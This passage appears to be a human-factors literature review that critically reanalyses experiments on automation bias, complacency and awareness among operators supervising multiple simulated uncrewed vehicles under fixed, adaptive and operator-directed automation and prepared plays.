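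On eight occasions, seven of them in the busy mission, participants destroyed a target that their commanders had removed from the list. Cummings and Mitchell suspect automation bias because participants at the super-active level made more of these errors than those at the passive and active levels. But participants at the manual level, who had no automated firing to be complacent about, also made more of them. Being too busy to read the cancellation message would explain the errors equally well. With so few errors and only three people per level, the differences were far from statistically significant.

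The clearest result was that participants at the active level did badly in the busy mission, scoring significantly lower than those at the super-active level. The active display was designed to help them manage their workload, but they reacted to its warnings of busy periods far in the future by asking for more and more schedule changes, and neglected what was happening at the time. The level of automation may have mattered less here than these warnings, which another system at the same level might not have.

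*Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) measured error detection more directly. The study analysed data from 41 participants, who each completed four five-minute missions, one at each of four levels of automation. In each mission, four aircraft searched for soldiers and photographed them. In the manual condition, the participant labelled every photograph as friend, enemy or neutral. In the advice condition, the software suggested a label, and in the consent condition it filled one in for the participant to confirm. In the veto condition (level 7), the software labelled the photograph and filed it as solved, but the participant could reopen it and correct the label.

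Each mission had 26 targets. The software failed to photograph two of them, and in the three conditions where it offered labels, it mislabeled two more. Participants could find the targets it had not photographed by watching the live video and taking photographs themselves.

| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
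| Workload (0–100) | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Participants who chose an unsafe route for a convoy | 4 of 41 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Overall scores in the veto condition were almost as good as in the consent condition, and both were significantly better than in the manual and advice conditions. But participants in the veto condition corrected the fewest wrong labels and found the fewest targets that the software had missed. The lower workload gave them time to watch the video, but they apparently did not use it to look for those targets.

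The overall score hides this because it mostly reflects the software's accuracy. If a participant in the veto condition had done nothing, the software alone would have identified 22 of the 26 targets, or 84.6%. If the score counts all 26, the average of 88.5% corresponds to 23 targets, so participants made up for about one of the software's four errors.

This is the best evidence from a multiple-vehicle simulation that a high fixed level of automation can make people miss errors, but each mission contained only two errors of each kind, and Rebensky and her co-authors report no statistical tests for the errors that participants caught. They also excluded six people whose trust ratings or number of manual photographs were far from the average, which may have removed some of the most complacent participants and some of the most suspicious. They did not measure situation awareness.

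### When a fixed level helps

Fixed automation can also leave a supervisor more aware than manual control does. In the main part of the 2009 Robotic NCO experiment, participants with always-on automated target recognition noticed more of the icons that jumped on the map, and answered more of the questions about the mission, than participants who did everything by hand. The software had taken over target recognition, which otherwise kept participants from looking at the map. A supervisor with no automation may know little about most of the vehicles she controls, because she can attend to only one at a time.

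The benefit depends on what operators do with the attention that automation frees. In Robotic NCO, participants had another task that required them to watch the map. In Rebensky et al.'s experiment, participants could ignore the software's errors, and nothing prompted them to look again. An experiment that measures only mission awareness or only error detection can therefore make fixed automation look better or worse than it is.

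Operators don't always check automation less when it does more. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch had 56 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. Some students diagnosed faults unaided, and others had one of three aids: one gave a diagnosis, one also listed the necessary repairs, and one carried out the repairs once the student approved. Students performed better and reported less workload with the aids, and the size of the benefit depended on how much the aid did. But complacency and automation bias appeared to a similar extent with all three aids. Only the students with the most automated aid had trouble when they had to go back to manual control.

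In a 2002 experiment with an earlier version of the same simulation, Lorenz and others found that people checked more with higher automation. The most automated aid carried out repairs unless the participant vetoed them. Participants with this aid spent more time verifying its diagnoses than those whose aid only recommended repairs, and they coped better when it broke down completely. Manzey and his colleagues caution that the two groups faced different time pressure and that practice had strong effects. But the result is plausible, because people who know the software is about to act have a good reason to check it, and the veto period gives them a fixed time to do so.

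In the second experiment by Manzey and his colleagues, a failure of the aid changed people's behaviour more than a period of reliable operation did. In earlier studies with the same simulation, people were more likely to accept a diagnosis without verifying it if they had never seen the aid fail in training. This fits the 1993 result, in which volunteers stayed alert if the automation's reliability kept changing. However, some people accept wrong advice even after looking at the contradictory reading, because they discount it or fail to take it in.

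A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey found that as automation does more, people perform better and have less workload while it works, but tend to have poorer situation awareness and perform worse when it fails. The harm was most likely to appear when automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. This matches Rovira's simulated battlefield, where wrong recommendations did much more damage than wrong information. Most of the evidence in the meta-analysis came from other kinds of work, so the boundary is less certain for someone supervising several vehicles.

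The harm that delegation is meant to remedy therefore depends on the fixed system. It is likely to be greatest if the software selects actions, rarely fails, and never requires a busy operator to look at the evidence. It may be small, or outweighed by the attention saved, if the software finds and organises information and the operator makes the decisions. How well delegation compares thus depends largely on which fixed system is chosen for the comparison. Operators who direct their own automation could easily catch more errors than the participants in Rebensky's veto condition, but so might operators of a fixed system that always required management by consent.

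## Are supervisors more aware when they set the automation themselves?

Few experiments have tested this with several uncrewed vehicles, and the one that comes closest did not include fixed automation. Kidwell, Calhoun, Ruff and Parasuraman (2012) used the Air Force's ALOA simulation, in which participants supervised several aircraft and did other tasks, including analysing images with an automated aid. In some trials they could change the aid's level of automation at any time, and in others the system changed it based on their performance. Every participant worked under both arrangements, so differences between people can't explain the results.

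Ruff and Calhoun report that participants did slightly better on a change-detection task when they controlled the level of automation, but took slightly longer over the images. Kidwell and his co-authors also found that participants had a higher workload and more confidence in their decisions when they set the level. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that delegating may keep operators involved and alert to unexpected events, but that managing the level takes work that a system-triggered scheme would avoid. They give no sample size or effect size, so readers cannot tell how small the benefit was or whether it was worth the extra time.

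Kidwell's participants were probably busy. Crystal Miller (2013), in *Evaluation of an Adaptive Automation Trigger Based on Task Performance*, describes a later ALOA experiment with similar tasks. In each 15-minute trial, her participants analysed 30 images, responded to 17 red aeroplanes, dealt with 17 aircraft health problems, and assigned and rerouted aircraft ten times. That is about five events a minute, not counting chat messages, compared with two a minute in Wohleber's two-hour study. If Kidwell's participants worked at a similar pace, they had the competing tasks that Parasuraman and Manzey consider necessary for complacency.

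The change-detection task in Crystal Miller's version used red aeroplanes, and she treated a response within six to nine seconds as normal. Change detection tests perception at most, so Kidwell's result doesn't show that operators who set the level themselves catch more of the automation's errors.

It also can't show that they would notice more than operators with fixed automation. Suppose people detect 60% of changes when the level is fixed, 50% when the system keeps changing it, and 55% when they change it themselves. An experiment like Kidwell's would find an advantage for operator-directed automation, even though people were less aware when they controlled the level than when it was fixed.

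Even the advantage over system-triggered automation has several possible explanations. Participants who set the level may have given the images lower priority and the rest of the display more attention, which would explain both their better detection and their slower image analysis. They may also have kept the image aid at a higher level than the system would have, which would have left them fewer images to judge and more time to watch the rest of the display. To isolate the effect of choosing, an experimenter would have to give another group the same levels at the same times without letting them choose.

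### Choosing what a planner aims for

An MIT experiment did include a fixed system, but it gave operators a different kind of choice. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (Clare, Cummings and colleagues, 2012), 30 people each supervised three aircraft, one of them armed, and a boat. The vehicles searched an area for ten hidden targets, tracked them, and destroyed the hostile ones when the rules allowed. Software divided the tasks among the vehicles. When it found a plan at least 5% better than the current one, it alerted the operator, who could accept, reject or modify the new plan. Only the operator could identify targets and approve weapon launches.

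The planner compared plans using an objective function, a formula that scores how well each plan meets certain goals. One group's formula was fixed. The other two groups could change the formula during the mission by choosing among five goals: covering more area, carrying out the operator's own search requests, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets, and saving fuel. One of these groups could select only one goal at a time, and the other could select any combination. A selected goal had a weight of 1, which was 20 times the weight of most unselected goals (0.05).

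All three groups worked at the same level of automation, in which the software proposed a plan and the operator decided whether to use it. An operator who selected "target tracking" changed the software's goal but not its authority. Stating goals is only one part of what Miller and Parasuraman mean by delegation. The experiment can therefore support the idea that stating goals keeps people aware, but it does not test whether choosing the level of automation does.

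Each person completed two 20-minute missions. In one, the orders stayed the same. In the other, new orders arrived every five minutes, so an operator might have to search for new targets at first and focus on tracking later. Clare and colleagues measured awareness in two ways. They sent the operator questions about the mission in a chat window and scored her answers. They also sent her intelligence about targets she had labelled "unknown", and recorded how many she correctly relabelled as hostile or friendly.

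The table gives the main results. The p-values are for comparisons with the fixed-formula group.

| | Fixed formula | One goal at a time | Any combination of goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of chat answers | – | No clear difference (p = 0.551) | Higher (p = 0.057) |
| Accuracy of relabelling | – | Higher (p = 0.019) | Higher (p = 0.003) |
| Confidence | – | No clear difference (p = 0.430) | Higher (p = 0.001) |
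| Average changes of goal per mission | Not possible | 28.3 | 12.4 |
| Operators who destroyed a target when forbidden | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The group that could combine goals was clearly better than the fixed group at relabelling targets, but its advantage on the chat questions fell just short of the usual threshold for significance. Both results are weaker than they look, because Clare and colleagues treated the 60 scores, two from each participant, as if they came from 60 different people. Someone who does well in one mission tends to do well in the other, so a second score from the same person adds less information than a score from a new person.

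Before comparing pairs of groups, Clare and colleagues tested whether the three groups differed at all, and found p-values of 0.046 for the chat answers and 0.006 for relabelling. If each person's second score added no information to the first, a rough calculation gives p-values of about 0.22 and 0.08 for the same differences between groups. The appropriate values probably lie between these extremes. The evidence for better relabelling may still hold, but the evidence for better chat answers probably does not.

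Relabelling is an unusual measure of awareness. The operator had to read a message, find the target on the map, and remember to change its label. Each mission had only four such targets. An operator who understood the situation but was too busy to change a label would score badly, as would one who had not read the message.

How often operators made a choice does not explain their awareness. The group limited to one goal changed it about every 42 seconds on average, while the group that could combine goals made a change about every 97 seconds. But the one-goal group's chat answers were significantly less accurate than those of the group that could combine goals, and about as accurate as those of the group with no choice.

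The paper's abstract credits the more flexible planner with "fewer interventions", but this is true only in comparison with the planner that limited operators to one goal at a time. Operators who could combine goals could not have made fewer changes than the fixed group, which had no goals to change. They made fewer changes than the one-goal group because the one-goal interface created extra work, making operators cycle through the goals to find an acceptable plan.

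The restrictive interface may also have caused serious mistakes. In the mission with changing orders, three people in the one-goal group destroyed a hostile target during the first ten minutes, when their orders forbade it, and nobody in the other groups did so. If each group had ten people, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.03 for this difference. Clare and colleagues could not tell whether inexperience, poor training or the design caused these mistakes. Operators who were constantly adjusting the planner may have lost track of what they were allowed to do.

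Clare and colleagues think the more flexible interface improved awareness by involving operators in managing the goals. Its list of goals may instead have helped by reminding them what the mission was about. Participants in all three groups relabelled targets more accurately in the mission where new orders arrived every five minutes, and Clare and colleagues suggest that the frequent reminders may have helped. A fixed system that displayed the current orders prominently might provide the same benefit without offering any choice. An experimenter could test this by showing one group the list of goals and letting another group change it.

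The choice did not seem to add much work. The groups did not differ significantly in how much of the mission they spent busy or in how busy they felt. In the mission with changing orders, but not the one with constant orders, people who could combine goals answered two timed chat questions faster than the fixed group, which suggests they had some attention to spare. These results are more encouraging than Kidwell's, perhaps because operators had to visit the planning screen anyway and could change a goal while they were there.

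Overall mission performance did not differ significantly among the three groups, whether measured by the area they searched, the targets they found, the time they spent tracking them, or the number of hostile targets they destroyed. People who could combine goals still rated their own performance higher than the other groups rated theirs, so their confidence is poor evidence that choosing helped them.

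Clare and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a similar mismatch. Six participants planned missions for several uncrewed aircraft in advance, and could sometimes adjust five factors in the planner's formula. They rated the interface that offered the most control highest, but produced the best plans, judged by target value and mission time, with one that did not let them adjust the formula. The other plans may have been worse only by those measures, because participants said afterwards that they had also considered risk and other factors.

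### Controlling one step of an automated process

An operator can also control part of an automated process without choosing its overall level. Ruff and Calhoun describe an experiment on switching between the cameras of two aircraft that are far apart. An abrupt switch can disorient the operator, who suddenly sees unfamiliar ground. The Air Force researchers therefore designed an aid that appears to fly the viewer up from the first camera, across to a high view over the second aircraft, and down to its camera.

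The researchers compared three versions. In one, the picture simply switched. In the automatic version, the high view lasted two seconds before the descent began. In the semi-automatic version, the operator could look around from above with a joystick and press a button when she was ready to descend. The researchers expected the high view to make her more aware of the area around the second aircraft, and so help her decide where to point the camera.

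The results supported using a transition and suggested that operators should control the high view. This is one of the few comparisons in which people with some control did better than people with a fixed, fully automatic system. However, the operators in control could also look at the high view for longer than two seconds, so the benefit could have come from the extra viewing time rather than the control. Ruff and Calhoun acknowledge that lengthening the automatic version might work as well.

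### Tasking teams of vehicles

Experiments on delegating to whole teams of robots have mostly measured performance. In the 2005 RoboFlag experiments, Parasuraman and others had operators direct simulated robots in a game of capture the flag, either individually or by calling up prepared plays. They reported benefits in mission success rates and completion times. Neither measures awareness, and awareness correlates only weakly with performance on average, so it is risky to infer one from the other. Perceptronics Solutions (2007), the company behind the delegation interface that Freedy and colleagues describe, noted that there were few experiments on people supervising uncrewed vehicles.

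The Air Force laboratory later developed FLEX-IT, an interface that lets an operator switch between flying an aircraft by hand and starting a series of automated tasks with a spoken command. Ruff and Calhoun report that 19 operators of uncrewed aircraft found it promising, particularly for switching between levels of control. In a later trial with 90-minute sessions, pilots and video gamers asked for more flexibility and better usability. These opinions about the interface don't show how much its users knew about their vehicles.

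FLEX-IT also has an intermediate level, at which the operator bends a line on the map to show where an aircraft should fly next. In a small experiment, people usually drew a complex path in less than a minute. Ruff and Calhoun estimate that this would take about 90% less attention than flying the path by hand, and hope that operators would spend the freed time on their other vehicles. But operators may not do so, since Rebensky and colleagues' participants apparently didn't use their spare time to look for missed targets.

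In newer designs, the operator chooses between whole plans. *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) presents a display for a fighter pilot who also manages a group of drones. If a missile system appears near the target, for example, the planning software proposes two alternatives to the current plan. The pilot sees the expected success and risk of each plan side by side, and can open a map or timeline to see how they differ. She can also adapt a plan before accepting it.

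Comparing plans this way could make a pilot think about consequences, which setting a level of automation doesn't require. But she could also look only at the summary percentages and accept the plan with the highest expected success, without noticing which drone it puts at risk. Ernst and colleagues developed the design with fighter pilots and intend to have pilots evaluate it next. Earlier simulation studies of the same style of display found that people could identify abnormal system states accurately, but the people in those studies were monitoring a system, not choosing between plans.

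Ernst and colleagues also cite a 2017 meta-analysis by Hocraffer and Nam, who examined 27 papers on interfaces for managing swarms of uncrewed aircraft. Tailoring the interface to the user and the mission, and automating more of the swarm's work, seemed to improve awareness and workload. Hocraffer and Nam also recommended avoiding frequent task switching, because it harms awareness. Operator-directed automation could help awareness by letting a supervisor tailor the system, but could also harm it by giving her another task to switch to.

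### What operators do with the choice

Whether choosing the level of automation helps also depends on which level people choose. Ruff and Calhoun report that in Kidwell's experiment, extraversion correlated very strongly with the level participants chose for the image aid. Highly extraverted people chose the highest level, at which they had to respond only to veto the aid's answer, while less extraverted people chose a medium level, at which the aid needed their consent.

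The finding should be replicated before anyone designs an interface around it. In small experiments, only strong correlations reach significance. With 12 participants, as in an earlier ALOA experiment, a correlation has to be at least 0.58 to be significant at the usual threshold. That experiment linked personality traits to performance in complicated ways. People who scored high on a trait labelled "Emotion" were more accurate at routing aircraft at either level of automation, but more accurate at assigning tasks only at the high level. With many traits, tasks and levels to compare, some of these links may be due to chance.

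Attentional control, the ability to focus, ignore distractions and shift between tasks, might also affect the choice. In *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals*, Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018) measured it in 303 students with a questionnaire, then tested 18 students with low scores and 18 with high scores. In a task that didn't involve vehicles, these students judged whether lines on a screen and tones in their headphones were short or long, with help from software that was right 90% of the time.

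The students could switch among four levels of automation as often as they liked. At the highest level, the software gave the answer and the student had three seconds to veto it. Students with low attentional control spent 44% of their time at this level, compared with 29% for those with high attentional control. But the students varied so much that the overall test for a link between attentional control and the chosen level was not significant. The evidence that the task affected their choice was firmer. Students spent 41% of their time at the highest level when they had to judge both lines and tones, and 30% when they had to judge only one.

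If supervisors of uncrewed vehicles behave similarly, they will hand the most work to the automation when they are busiest. That is a sensible way to manage workload and one of the main reasons to give them a choice, but Parasuraman and Manzey would expect them to check the automation least at those times.

Choosing high automation could therefore cancel any benefit of choosing. Let g be the increase in the proportion of errors that an operator catches because she sets the level herself. Let L be the proportion she loses when she works at the veto level instead of the consent level, and s the share of errors that occur while she is at the veto level. Compared with an operator whose system always requires consent, she catches more errors only if:

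g > sL

Suppose that people catch 70% of errors at the consent level and 50% at the veto level, so that L is 20 percentage points, and that choosing the level adds five points. An operator who chooses will catch fewer errors than one fixed at the consent level if more than a quarter of the errors occur while she is at the veto level. Thropp's students spent 41% of their time at their highest level when they had two tasks. If 41% of the errors occurred while the operator was at the veto level, she would catch about three percentage points fewer than an operator fixed at the consent level, but still far more than one fixed at the veto level.

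Thropp and colleagues also tested 32 other students who could not change the level of automation. They conclude that students performed better with fixed automation, possibly because those with a choice had to attend to managing the level or did not recognise when they needed help. This evidence is weak because they compared two separate experiments instead of randomly assigning students to have a choice or not, so the students with fixed automation may have been better at the task. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that, in a task with uncrewed vehicles, letting people choose how much the automation disclosed did not make them more accurate than a fixed setting did.

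High automation can still be the right choice, however. Among Thropp's students with fixed automation, those at the high level had an average sensitivity (d′) of 2.27, compared with 1.77 for those who answered first and then saw the software's answer. The software detected 90% of targets and raised false alarms on 10% of the other signals, which corresponds to a d′ of about 2.56. Students at the high level would therefore have done better, on average, if they had never used the veto. An operator may be right to delegate a difficult judgement and not intervene, if the software is good and an occasional error is tolerable.

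### Overruling the planner

Operators can also use their freedom to intervene too much. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, studied people who used planning software to supervise a network of different kinds of uncrewed vehicles. The software prompted operators to consider new plans at one of three rates, but they could ignore the prompts and ask for new plans when they wanted.

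Frequent replanning could create a high workload and eventually worsen performance. Operators who ignored the software's prompts and forced rapid replans added to their own workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity. Those who worked with the prompts did better, even though they took the initiative less often, which suggests that directing automation does not help simply by keeping people active.

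The experiment doesn't show that ignoring the prompts caused all of the harm. Poor performance was also associated with a negative attitude to uncrewed aircraft, while people with video game experience tended to cooperate more with the software and perform better. Someone who distrusts the vehicles, or has already lost track of them, may keep asking for new plans because she doesn't like what she sees. Replanning would then be partly a symptom of her difficulties. An experimenter could separate cause from symptom by limiting how often some randomly chosen operators could replan.

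Cummings and colleagues report effects on workload and performance, so their findings bear only indirectly on awareness. But they give a reason not to treat frequent intervention as a sign that a supervisor is well informed. Following the prompts is not a reliable sign either. Operators who followed them did well in this simulation, but a supervisor who accepted every new plan would do equally well until the planner made a serious mistake, which that supervisor would be the least likely to notice.

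## Do prepared plays make supervisors miss what the plays do not cover?

A supervisor who calls a play accepts a whole plan at once, most of which someone else worked out before the mission. This saves time, but nobody can prepare a play for every situation. A supervisor who is used to the plays working may be slow to notice a situation that none of them suits, or may be out of practice when she has to handle it manually.

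### From the call to the finished task

Christopher Miller explains plays with the "Hail Mary" from American football, in which many players run far down the field and the quarterback throws a long pass to one of them. The name refers to both a goal, gaining a lot of ground, and a limited range of ways to reach it. Running with the ball might gain as much ground but would not be a Hail Mary. Within those limits, the players decide their own paths and timing. The captain can narrow the limits by telling four players exactly where to run, or turn the play into a new one by having the quarterback fake the pass and run.

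Software for uncrewed vehicles can represent a play as a hierarchy of tasks, from a goal such as watching a road down to waypoints and camera angles. If an operator calls the play without giving further instructions, the software makes every choice below the goal.

*Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control* (Fern, Draper and colleagues, 2018) describes three plays in a simulator used by NASA and the US Army. The operator called a play from a menu, then either picked the aircraft or let the software pick from those she controlled. With "Surveillance", the software sent aircraft to circle one or more places and pointed their cameras at them. With "Route Recon", it worked out a flight path around a road, starting from wherever the aircraft were when she called the play, and swept the cameras along the road. With "Prosecute Target", it locked the cameras onto a target the operator had selected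 and put a laser and a missile on standby. The operator still had to switch on the laser and fire.

None of these plays completes the operator's task. After calling Surveillance, she still has to look at the video and recognise the vehicles in it. If she treats the call as the end of the job, nobody will be watching the video, even though the camera is pointed at the right building.

Miller adds that every instruction depends on priorities that nobody states. A captain doesn't have to tell his players not to shoot their opponents, and a quarterback who can't get the pass away may run instead because he knows the team wants to gain ground. Uncrewed aircraft lack this common sense, so designers build in defaults, such as flying to a set point if the radio link drops. Miller also wants the software to warn the operator before it starts a play that would run the fuel down to its reserve. He still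 expects the combination of explicit instructions and built-in defaults to produce some surprises in any moderately complex system.

### When no play fits

Researchers who develop plays use the term "non-optimal play environment" for a situation in which no play does what the operator needs, or the only one available fits poorly. In the convoy mission, for example, an overturned cart might block the road when the robots have plays only for finding and clearing mines. The operator would then have to drive a robot by hand to push the cart aside. If she called the mine-clearing play because it was the closest match, the robot might inspect the cart, find no mine and move on.

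A play that doesn't fit the situation is usually easiest to spot when its goal is wrong. Suppose a supervisor calls the Surveillance play on a building, and the man she is looking for walks out and down the street. The aircraft keeps circling the building, and anyone watching the video can see that he has gone.

It is harder to notice that a play has the right goal but an unsuitable method. Route Recon might sweep a camera along the whole road while tall buildings hide one stretch from the entire flight path. A bad default can be harder still to notice. If enemy forces have occupied the default point that aircraft fly to when they lose contact, the display may look normal until a link drops.

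Miller argues that giving an order helps a supervisor notice departures from it, but this argument doesn't cover these cases. An aircraft that correctly carries out an unsuitable play does exactly what she expects. Her expectations should help her notice errors in how a play is carried out, but they could make it harder to notice that she chose an unsuitable play.

Complacency is only one problem that could arise. An operator may check the video as often as she should and recognise that no play fits, but recover slowly because she has seldom flown by hand. Or she may notice the problem at once but still choose the play that is the closest match, because it's quick and has worked before. To tell these failures apart, an experimenter needs to record when she first reacts, what she tries and how long it takes to work, as well as whether she completes the task.

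Plays could also free operators' attention, making them better at handling what the plays don't cover. An operator without plays might know how to move the cart but be too busy with the aircraft to try.

### Better on average

Several early experiments tested plays with multiple aircraft. In 2010, Shaw and others gave operators of three simulated aircraft three levels of delegation. In 2011, Miller, Shaw and others reported three experiments on non-optimal play environments and a taxonomy of these environments. Fern and colleagues cite both works and a 2009 study by Fern and Shively as evidence that plays improve mission performance and workload compared with manual control or automation for single aircraft.

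These benefits are a good reason to develop plays, but they don't show that operators noticed when a play fitted badly. Suppose operators without plays deal correctly with 60% of events of every kind. If plays raise this to 70% for the nine events in ten that they suit, and lower it to 30% for the rest, overall performance rises to 66%, even though operators are half as likely to deal correctly with the events that plays don't suit.

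To test whether plays make supervisors miss events the plays do not cover, an experimenter has to score those events separately and also give them to operators who have never had plays. The comparison is needed because an event that no play covers may be hard for everyone. Only a larger drop in performance among operators who are used to plays would suggest that the plays caused the problem, and even that could reflect lost practice rather than poor checking.

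### Six pairs sharing a pool of aircraft

For their own experiment, Fern and colleagues recruited six pairs of friends or co-workers, all men aged 19 to 25 who played video games for at least ten hours a week and had no military or flying experience. Each pair shared three or five aircraft. Both partners could see the video from every aircraft, but only one could control a given aircraft at a time, and he had to approve any request to hand it over.

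In each eight-minute mission, one partner watched a building entrance in a town centre and the other watched a suburban road. They marked civilian vehicles, tracked military ones and answered chat messages. If a gun appeared on a military vehicle, they had to confirm what it was with a second aircraft's camera before firing. Each participant did four scored missions in each of three conditions: manual control, the three plays, and a set of sensor tools. The tools showed which aircraft had a view of a place, kept the same area of ground in the picture, and linked cameras to point at the same spot.

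| | Manual | Sensor tools | Plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall mission score | 61.6% | 47.5% | 66.2% |
| Armed vehicles attacked correctly | 56.2% | 32.3% | 60.4% |
| Time to attack in the town centre | 64.5 s | 32.2 s | 33.1 s |
| Civilian vehicles marked | 58.3% | 59.6% | 66.2% |
| Chat messages answered | 64.4% | 54.4% | 54.8% |
| Time to answer a message | 28.4 s | 32.1 s | 23.6 s |

Participants scored highest overall with plays, but not significantly higher than with manual control. Plays more clearly helped them mark civilian vehicles, answer messages quickly, and attack in the town centre, where plays roughly halved the time. Participants attacked there just as quickly with the sensor tools, so the time saved probably came from help pointing a second camera at the target, not from delegating a whole task. They reported moderate workload in all three conditions, with no significant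 differences.

The statistical results are less reliable than one might expect from the number of missions. The analysis accounted for differences between individuals but not between pairs, even though partners shared aircraft and one could do well at the other's expense. There were only six pairs, so a couple of unusually good or bad teams could have shifted the results noticeably.

The plays also suited the mission almost perfectly. The participants' main jobs were watching a place, watching a road and attacking a target, and there was a play for each. Fern and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to this match. They warn that a small set of plays is unlikely to suit missions in which the tasks change often.

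The experiment also included no deliberate failures, such as a play sending an aircraft to the wrong road or locking a camera onto the wrong vehicle, so participants had no such errors to catch. The four scored missions with plays lasted 32 minutes in total, too little time for participants to lose manual skills they had practised earlier the same day. The experiment therefore can't show whether plays cause complacency.

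The Prosecute Target play would have suited such a test. Under manual control, participants had to find the armed vehicle again with a second camera, so they had to look at it from another angle. The play could bring the second camera to the target for them. A complacent operator might treat the camera's arrival as confirmation of the target and fire without studying the picture. An experimenter could have the play sometimes lock onto a similar, unarmed vehicle nearby and count how many operators fired. In the actual experiment, participants lost 100 points for firing on the wrong vehicle, twice what they earned for a correct attack, but Fern and colleagues do not say how often this happened in each condition.

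Even that test would need more people. If each of the 12 participants had met one such error and caught it, the true miss rate could still have been as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. If partners warned each other, so that each pair counted as only one independent result, the limit would rise to 39%.

### Unanswered messages

The chat messages came closest to measuring awareness. They contained questions about the mission, such as how many targets a participant had tracked or how many aircraft he was controlling. The accuracy of the answers didn't differ significantly among the three conditions, which might suggest that plays left awareness unchanged.

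But Fern and colleagues counted correct answers as a share of all messages, including unanswered ones. Participants answered about 58% of messages on average and got about 57% of all messages right, so nearly every reply must have been correct. The score therefore mostly measured whether participants replied, and it can't be used to tell who knew more.

The share of messages that participants answered was about ten percentage points lower with plays than under manual control, which may still reflect a difference in attention. Fern and colleagues suggest the cause was "tunneling", in which people concentrate on one part of their work and neglect the rest. Manual control made participants use more of the screen, including the map near the chat window, while plays let them keep watching the video. Operators who don't look at the chat window might also miss a warning that a play no longer suits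 the mission.

The plays may not be the cause, however. Participants answered just as few messages with the sensor tools, which left them to fly the aircraft themselves. Both conditions involved an unfamiliar aid, and Fern and colleagues think the effect might fade as people become more skilled. The difference was also small, at about 0.6 of a message out of six. When participants did reply, they were about five seconds faster with plays than under manual control, which doesn't suggest that they had stopped paying attention to the chat window altogether.

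The overall score hid this neglect. Participants earned five points for correctly marking a civilian vehicle and lost two for missing one. They earned ten for correctly answering a message and lost five for missing one. The extra civilian vehicles that participants marked with plays therefore raised the score by about 17 points per mission, and the extra unanswered messages lowered it by about nine. Participants could attend less to part of their job and still improve their score, and they may have been right to do so given the priorities they had been told to follow.

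Participants were poor judges of how much the aids helped. They rated the sensor tools and the plays equally useful for the mission, averaging 6.75 out of 7, but with the tools they correctly attacked only about half as many armed vehicles as they did with the plays.

### Plays for a hundred vehicles

Some later systems give the supervisor few alternatives to plays. Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes field exercises at US military training sites in which a commander wearing a virtual reality headset directed a swarm by choosing plays and making minor adjustments to them. Smart Information Flow Technologies, the company behind Miller's work on plays, developed the interface. The exercises showed that one trained person can deploy such a swarm among buildings, but this does not establish whether that person would notice a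 play that was wrong for a particular street.

An operator with three aircraft can cancel a bad play and fly one of them by hand, but a commander with a hundred vehicles can take manual control of only a few. Even if she notices the problem, she can't correct it unless she can quickly alter the play or give the swarm a different one. Fern and colleagues likewise consider easy modification critical where tasks change frequently. A test with swarms would need to measure how long the commander takes to fix a play and what the other vehicles do meanwhile.

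## Does the benefit come from the operator's choice or from any change of automation level?

An operator who chooses when to hand a task to automation and when to take it back also experiences changes in the level of automation. Those changes might keep her alert even if someone else decided on them. Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested a version of this idea in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996). Their volunteers did the same cockpit tasks as in the 1993 complacency experiment, with the engine gauges automated.

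The volunteers completed three 30-minute sessions. In the middle of the second, one group took over the gauges for ten minutes and then returned them to the automation. In another group, only those who had been missing too many of the automation's failures took over. Control groups never took over. All the groups noticed few failures at first. The two groups with manual work noticed significantly more afterwards, even though nobody in them had chosen when to take over.

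The automation was handling the gauges again when the improvement appeared, so a lower level of automation at that moment can't explain it. Practice may have made the volunteers better at reading the gauges, or the manual work may have reminded them that faults occur. In either case, the direction of the change would matter, and switching between two highly automated settings might not help. Any interruption might also have worked, which the experimenters could have tested by giving another group a ten-minute rest.

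Operators who choose their own level of automation will get this benefit only if they sometimes take tasks back. A busy operator may never do so, but a system can require it.

### An aid that comes on halfway

The main Robotic NCO experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues compared fixed and system-triggered automation. Sixteen young adults each completed twelve five-minute missions, four in each of three conditions. In the manual condition, they identified all the aircraft's targets themselves. In the fixed condition, target-recognition software took over this task halfway through every mission. In the triggered condition, it took over at the same point only if the participant had noticed fewer than two of the four icon jumps so far. A spoken and written message announced that the software was taking over, and it stayed on until the mission ended.

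The "fixed" condition therefore also included a change of level, from manual work to automation. The experiment can't show whether changing the level is better than keeping it constant, and no participant could choose the level. It tests only whether the aid works better when poor performance triggers it.

| | Manual | Fixed | Triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon jumps noticed in the second half | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
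| Awareness questions right in the second half | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Time to acknowledge own call sign in the second half | 1.51 s | 1.48 s | 1.27 s |
| Workload for the whole mission (0–100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

The differences between the fixed and triggered conditions are statistically significant, except on the awareness questions. Even the better score on those questions is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

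Parasuraman and colleagues report that change detection improved by 112% with automation in general and by 54% when the automation was triggered rather than fixed, although their discussion gives 34% for the second gain. The averages in the table imply gains of about 123% and 35%. In each condition, the second halves of the four missions contained 16 icon jumps in total. Participants noticed an average of 3.6 without automation, 6.9 with the fixed aid and 9.2 with the triggered one.

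The advantage of the triggered aid is hard to explain, because the two automated conditions were almost identical. In the busier missions, every participant fell below the threshold, so the software came on at the same moment and with the same message as in the fixed condition. It stayed off in only four of the easier missions, so participants received the aid in 60 of the 64 triggered missions overall.

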